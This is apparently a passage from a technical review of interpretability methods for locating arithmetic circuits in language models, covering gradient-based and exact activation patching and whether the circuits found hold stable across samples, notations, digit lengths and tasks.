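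To handle prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans and add up the scores within each span. For sums, the spans could be the first operand, the operator, the second operand and "=". This would allow 9 + 73 and 47 + 35 to share a map in a model that tokenizes each digit separately. Scores can still cancel within a span. On the task about years, small circuits did worse when one span covered all four digits than when the first two and last two digits had separate spans. For models with single-digit tokens, it is therefore probably better to put the tens and units digits in separate spans.

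#### A map of mixed arithmetic

*Memory or Reasoning?* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied integrated gradients to arithmetic, keeping positions separate. The study used expressions such as "3 + (6 − 2) =", mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and made counterfactuals by randomly changing operands or operators. A circuit of the top 1% of connections recovered 85% of the full model's performance on average.

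In their map, MLPs at the operands matter only in roughly the first 30 layers, and MLPs at the last token matter from layer 31. This resembles the exact maps of simpler sums in other models. A separate test that doesn't rely on gradients also places the change around layer 30. They inserted single activations into a blank expression, "0 + (0 − 0) =", and checked which number the model produced. They could recover the operands from the operand positions until about layer 30, and intermediate and final results began to appear at the last token around layer 31.

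The signs in the map are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues report positive effects for the MLPs in layers 31 to 37 and negative ones for layers 41 to 44, using the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs. An exact patch can only increase that divergence or leave it at zero, so exact effects cannot have both signs. The negative scores must come from the blended states between the two prompts, where moving one component can bring the output closer to the original or push it further away. They may indicate that the late layers oppose the others, but confirming this would require exact patches scored by logit difference.

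### What exact patching does not fix

Exact patching corrects errors in the estimated effect, but a large exact effect doesn't mean that strengthening the component would help the model. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how models close nested brackets in code. They ranked attention heads by exact patching effect, following Nikankin and colleagues' method. Amplifying the top-ranked heads worked about as well as the paper's own method in models with more than a billion parameters, but it failed in smaller ones.

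Their own method ranked heads by how reliably each head's output promoted the correct token. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying the ten top-ranked heads raised accuracy on four closing brackets to about 100%. When they also amplified five heads that patching had identified at earlier positions, accuracy fell to 4%. These five heads seem to do necessary intermediate work that goes wrong when their output is too strong.

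The reliability ranking also helped with arithmetic. Amplifying 30 heads raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy on addition from 82% to 84%. Measuring a component's direct contribution to the logits takes little compute and needs no gradients but, like any measure of direct effects, it misses the components at the operands.

### Estimating first, then checking

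Gradient estimates are most useful for deciding what to patch. Exact patching will expose false positives. Missed components are a bigger problem, because nobody will check them unless the procedure also patches some components with low estimates.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, studied how the errors are distributed. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a single prompt, many of the remaining errors had the same sign, so Zhang et al. measured a small sample exactly and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only for exact patches of the top-ranked neurons. Their tasks were sentences about names, factual questions and subject–verb agreement, so the gain may differ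 for arithmetic.

For a map of attention heads on "47 + 35 =" and similar prompts, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Estimate the effect of every head at every position, using the logit difference and keeping the positions separate. In Llama 3 8B this gives 4,096 cells. Use integrated gradients if the computing budget allows.
2. Patch the 200 cells with the largest estimates exactly, whatever their sign, and use the exact values in the map.
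3. Patch 100 of the remaining cells exactly, drawn at random from the whole range of estimates.
4. Compare the estimates with the exact effects in the random sample. If most of the errors have the same sign, shift the unmeasured estimates by the median error. If the sample contains large effects that the estimates missed, patch more cells.

This takes 300 exact patches per prompt pair instead of 4,096. The random sample gives a good estimate of the typical error, but it can easily miss a few large errors. Even if none of the 100 sampled cells has a large effect, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of the remaining 3,896 cells that do is about 3%, or roughly 115 cells.

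Kramár and colleagues offer a stronger check for such cases. They patch many random groups of the remaining components and compare the average effect of groups that contain a given component with that of groups that don't. Each run provides information about every component, and a statistical test sets an upper limit on the effects that the estimates could have missed. The test assumes that effects roughly add up within a group. Backup heads violate that assumption, so if an arithmetic map might contain them, the suspected heads still need exact patches, both alone and together.

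## Whether the maps survive a change of prompts or sample

A map made from "47 + 35 =" and a hundred similar prompts is useful only if it also holds for sums that the experimenter didn't try. There are four ways to check this, and a changed map means something different in each case.

| What changes | Example | What a different map could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The sample | Another 100 random two-digit sums | The sample was too small, or several components are interchangeable |
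| The template or notation | "forty-seven plus thirty-five is" | The old map partly reflected how the model reads digits |
| The operand range or number of digits | 4718 + 3526 | The model may add longer numbers differently |
| The counterfactual | 47 − 35 in place of 21 + 58 | The two pairs differ in other information, so the map should change |

Changing the template also changes the prompts, so differences between the maps from two templates are hard to interpret until the experimenter knows how much the maps from two samples of one template differ.

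### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If each circuit were a random selection of a fraction f of all components, the expected overlap between two circuits would be about f/(2 − f). That is 0.005 for circuits with 1% of the components, 0.05 for 10% and 0.18 for 30%. For short lists, it is simpler to count the components they share. Two random lists of 20 attention heads from Llama 3 8B's 1,024 would share 0.4 heads on average, and would share three or more less than 1% of the time.

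These figures are right only if every component is equally likely to make the list, which can be far from true. Li and Subramani searched for circuits in Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 attention heads and 26 MLPs. Their addition circuits of 24 components consisted almost entirely of MLPs. Any two sets of 24 MLPs out of 26 must share at least 22, so their overlap can't be lower than about 0.85, whatever the tasks. In the Gemma models, the circuit for evaluating logical expressions was identical to the one for sentences like the one about John and Mary. Drawing heads and MLPs separately would give a fairer estimate of chance overlap.

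Rank correlation (usually Spearman's ρ) compares two whole rankings and needs no cut-off. It is 1 if both rankings have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. However, thousands of components with almost no effect count as much as the few important ones. Rankings from two different tasks can also correlate well above 0, because some components have large effects on almost any prompt. The correlation with the ranking from an unrelated task is therefore a better baseline than zero.

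Another option is to find a circuit on one set of prompts and measure its faithfulness on another. This tests whether the circuit still works, which neither overlap nor rank correlation does.

Resampling shows how uncertain a single map is. The experimenter draws 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, recalculates the ranking, and does this a thousand times. The share of repetitions in which a head stays in the top 20 measures how secure its place is. This doesn't require running the model again. Suppose two heads have average effects of 0.10 and 0.07, and each effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two vary independently, a new sample of 100 pairs would reverse their order about 24% of the time, compared with about 1% for a sample of 1,000.

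### A new sample of the same sums

Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including two-digit addition, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used integrated gradients to select the top 10% of components as that prompt's circuit, counting each attention head or whole MLP as one component. The components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up 88.6% of an individual prompt's circuit in the median case across models and tasks.

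When they repeated the search with single MLP neurons, the figure was 3.9%. This is still far above chance, since with random selections almost no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuits had about 24,000 neurons each. About 850 neurons recurred in at least half of these circuits, and setting those 850 to zero eliminated the model's accuracy on addition. Smaller circuits overlapped proportionally more. When each circuit contained only the top 1% of neurons, or about 2,400, about 350 still recurred.

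The strongest neurons recur across sums, while the many weaker ones change. Nikankin and colleagues found that many neurons respond only to certain ranges of numbers, so some change is to be expected, since 47 + 35 and 96 + 88 would activate different neurons.

An average over 100 sums can be stable from sample to sample even if the individual sums differ a lot. None of the four arithmetic studies discussed in this section repeats its search on a second sample of the same kind of prompt, so the best evidence comes from a copying task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models a string of random words, repeated its opening, and tested whether the model continued with the word that came next the first time. Their search removed connections whose exact patching effect was below a threshold. They ran it on three independent samples of about 1,000 prompts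 for each condition.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, pairs of circuits from the same condition had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with about 0.014 expected by chance. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their connections. Nearly half of each circuit therefore changed with the sample, even though the researchers used exact patching and far more prompts than most arithmetic studies.

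Gradient estimates may add to the problem. Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, which found that gradient-based scores vary greatly between inputs and that the resulting circuits depend on the search settings. This is separate from how accurate the estimates are on a fixed sample, because a method could estimate every patch perfectly and still produce an unstable ranking if the true effects vary from one sum to the next.

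### New notation

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* compares problems written as symbols, Python code and short word problems in three Llama models. The researchers used 100 correctly answered prompts per operator and format to rank the MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards at the last token. They shortlisted neurons by gradient, then patched those exactly. The overlap between the three formats was highest when they kept about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and fell as they added weaker ones.

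They then tested the shared neurons on another 100 prompts. In Llama 3 8B, replacing all the other late MLP neurons with averages preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction. Keeping random groups of the same size instead did much worse. Because the test left attention and the first 16 layers intact, it shows that the formats share the late neurons, but not that they share the whole calculation. Mamidanna and colleagues found that a route that was enough for bare sums failed almost completely on word problems and code. Notation may therefore affect how the numbers reach the last token more than what happens there.

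The researchers also took problems that the model solved when written as code but got wrong when written as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activation states in one circuit, not from different circuits. But the successful run has already computed the answer, and copying neurons that write the answer to the output would copy the answer too. The result shows that the shared neurons use compatible signals in both formats, but not where the failed run went wrong, which could have been in an earlier component that only one format uses.

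The neurons' apparent roles were less consistent than their locations. The researchers labeled each neuron by the patterns it responds to, such as a range of results or a particular remainder. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats, but for the other operators only 20% to 25% did. The labels still overlapped well above chance, with an average three-way overlap of 0.64.

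Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared numerals with number words in five models, using three-term problems such as "2 * 12 + 3". They kept the top 2.5% of connections for each task as its circuit, then ran each circuit on the other tasks' prompts. In Qwen3 8B, the number-word circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on sums in numerals, about the same as the numeral circuit's 0.60. In Gemma 2 2B, the number-word circuit scored 0.26 and the numeral circuit 0.41. They scored only the first token of the answer, which for Qwen's numerals is a single digit.

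### More digits

Sun made a separate ranking of about 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B for every combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits, 64 in all. Linking combinations whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or more gave roughly five groups:

- both operands the same length
- lengths that differ by one digit
- a longer first operand
- a longer second operand
- a second operand with only one digit

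The number of groups depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 combinations formed one group, and 80% of the groups appeared between thresholds of 0.58 and 0.79. A second sample for each combination would help choose a threshold. If two samples of three-digit sums correlated at only 0.65, for example, a correlation of 0.6 between three-digit and four-digit sums would hardly be evidence of a difference.

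Sun connects the groups to the model's accuracy, which could differ by more than 20 percentage points when the longer operand came second instead of first. He infers that Gemma doesn't treat addition as commutative. The accuracies alone are good evidence for that. The circuits add less evidence, because swapping the operands also changes the digits' distances from "=", so heads that attend a certain distance back could change even if the rest of the calculation stayed the same.

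Accuracy declined smoothly within two of the groups, and Sun's fitted curves explain over 99% of the variation. But each curve has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only about eight points, so a close fit to a smooth decline isn't surprising.

### A new counterfactual

Patching with a different kind of counterfactual tests something different, so the maps needn't agree. Stolfo and colleagues' same-result test, for instance, relies on the map changing. Maps made with different counterfactuals of the same kind, such as 21 + 58 and 64 + 12 for the original 47 + 35, should agree once the experimenter has averaged over enough pairs.

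The studies discussed here don't test how changing the counterfactual affects which circuits a search finds on arithmetic tasks. Li and Subramani did compare two ways of removing a circuit, setting its components to zero and replacing their activations with averages. Across pairs of tasks, the drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.97. But they removed the same circuits both times, so this doesn't show that a search with another counterfactual would find the same circuits.

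### Two readings of low overlap

If two searches find different components, the search may be unstable, so that noise affects which components it selects. Or the model may have several sets of components that can do the same job, and each search finds a valid one. The model may also solve the two sets of prompts in different ways, but neither of the first two explanations implies this.

Makou and colleagues designed their copying experiment to distinguish these cases. They kept the task the same but divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a condition that mixed the bands. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average overlap between circuits was 0.385 within a condition and 0.366 between conditions. Word frequency therefore affected the circuits slightly (difference 0.019, 95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.030), but most of the disagreement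 also appeared between samples from the same band. Without the within-condition figure, a reader might have wrongly concluded that rare and common words needed largely different circuits.

Makou and colleagues then looked at the connections that appeared in only one condition's circuits. Only 1% to 2% of these recurred in all three samples, which suggests that the search is unstable. But when they added these connections to the core that all the circuits shared, accuracy on the other conditions rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition where the search had found them. The condition-specific connections solved nothing without the core, and adding the same number of random connections to the core helped very little.

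The evidence therefore supports parts of both readings. The circuits shared a core of necessary connections, and the search chose the rest from a set of largely interchangeable ones. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Activations from one band also worked in place of those from another.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect a difference when one exists. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They first confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components in six of these models. The same search and transfer tests then detected the difference.

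The most informative missing experiment for arithmetic is probably to run Sun's circuits on one another's prompts. If the circuit for a two-digit number plus a seven-digit number also worked with the operands reversed, we could infer little about the method of addition from the low correlation between the two circuits' rankings. Sun acknowledges that different circuits can carry out the same procedure. Larger samples would also help. If noise causes the disagreement between samples, their overlap should keep rising as they grow, but it could level off at a lower value if components are interchangeable.

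The result on copying is easier to apply to a new sample of sums than to longer sums. Changing a word's frequency leaves the task unchanged, but adding digits creates more columns and possibly more carries, so a model is more likely to use different components. Makou and colleagues also treated each connection as a single unit across the whole prompt, so their tests could have missed differences between token positions.

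### Why a faithful circuit may be neither unique nor specific

High faithfulness shows that a circuit is sufficient under the test conditions, but several different circuits can be sufficient. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the possible explanations of small networks trained on logical functions in another 2025 study, summarised by Makou and colleagues. They found many circuits that made no errors, often with several valid interpretations each. There is no reason to expect a larger model such as Llama 3 8B to have only one such circuit, although nobody can enumerate its circuits to check.

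Different search methods can also disagree on the same prompts. Li and Subramani compared integrated gradients with relevance patching, which changes how gradients pass through the model to estimate patching effects better. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that integrated gradients found for different tasks. Some of the disagreement may come from the setup, because relevance patching took its gradients on the counterfactual prompt, while integrated gradients averaged them between the original and counterfactual prompts.

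The faithfulness score also depends on the details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that it changes with how an experimenter replaces activations outside the circuit, and that an average can hide failures on individual inputs. If a circuit scores 1.5 on half of the sums and 0.5 on the other half, its average is a perfect 1. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only those the search had chosen, also inflates results. It raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

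Only tests on other tasks can show that a circuit is specific to arithmetic. The table gives the faithfulness of Kisako and colleagues' circuits on the same arithmetic problems written in numerals.

| Task used to find the circuit | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same problems in numerals | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| The problems in number words | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| School word problems | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
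| Rewriting numerals as words | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Rewriting words as numerals | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Finding the part to calculate first | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Choosing "is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Naming the category of a thing | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits. Qwen's arithmetic circuit clearly fits this conclusion, with a faithfulness of only −0.01 to 0.07 on the four language tasks. The separation is less clear when language circuits are tested on arithmetic, since Llama's circuit for naming categories did more than half as well there as its arithmetic circuit.

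The rewriting tasks are the most revealing control because they use the same expressions but require no calculation. In Qwen, the circuit for rewriting words as numerals recovered 90% as much arithmetic performance as the arithmetic circuit did. Much of what the two circuits share may only read the numbers and move them to where the model uses them. The rewriting circuits transferred less when Kisako and colleagues instead used the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 on its own task. They attribute this to the removal of unnecessary connections, but the circuits also became smaller, which would lower their scores on most tasks.

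Comparing the circuits with random ones of the same size would help to interpret the lower scores. A score of 0.24 is notable if random circuits score zero, but not if they score 0.2. Makou and colleagues compared each of their circuits with 100 random ones and found that the real circuit always did better. In the study of symbols, words and code, a comparison with random neurons showed that not just any group of that size would work. It didn't show whether the selected neurons are specific to arithmetic or help to produce any number. Testing that would need a control such as the number-retrieval questions that Stolfo and colleagues used.

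Li and Subramani used both kinds of control. On average, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When they removed only the components of a task's circuit that another task's circuit lacked, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. So part of the addition circuit seems fairly specific to addition, although the average over whole circuits doesn't show this.

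For their random control, they drew components from outside the circuit and tried to match the circuit's mix of heads and MLPs. But in Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit already contained all 28 MLPs, which left none for the control. The comparison therefore can't show that these MLPs matter more for addition than other MLPs would. Single neurons avoid this problem because there are hundreds of thousands to draw from. Neuron circuits were also much more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons.
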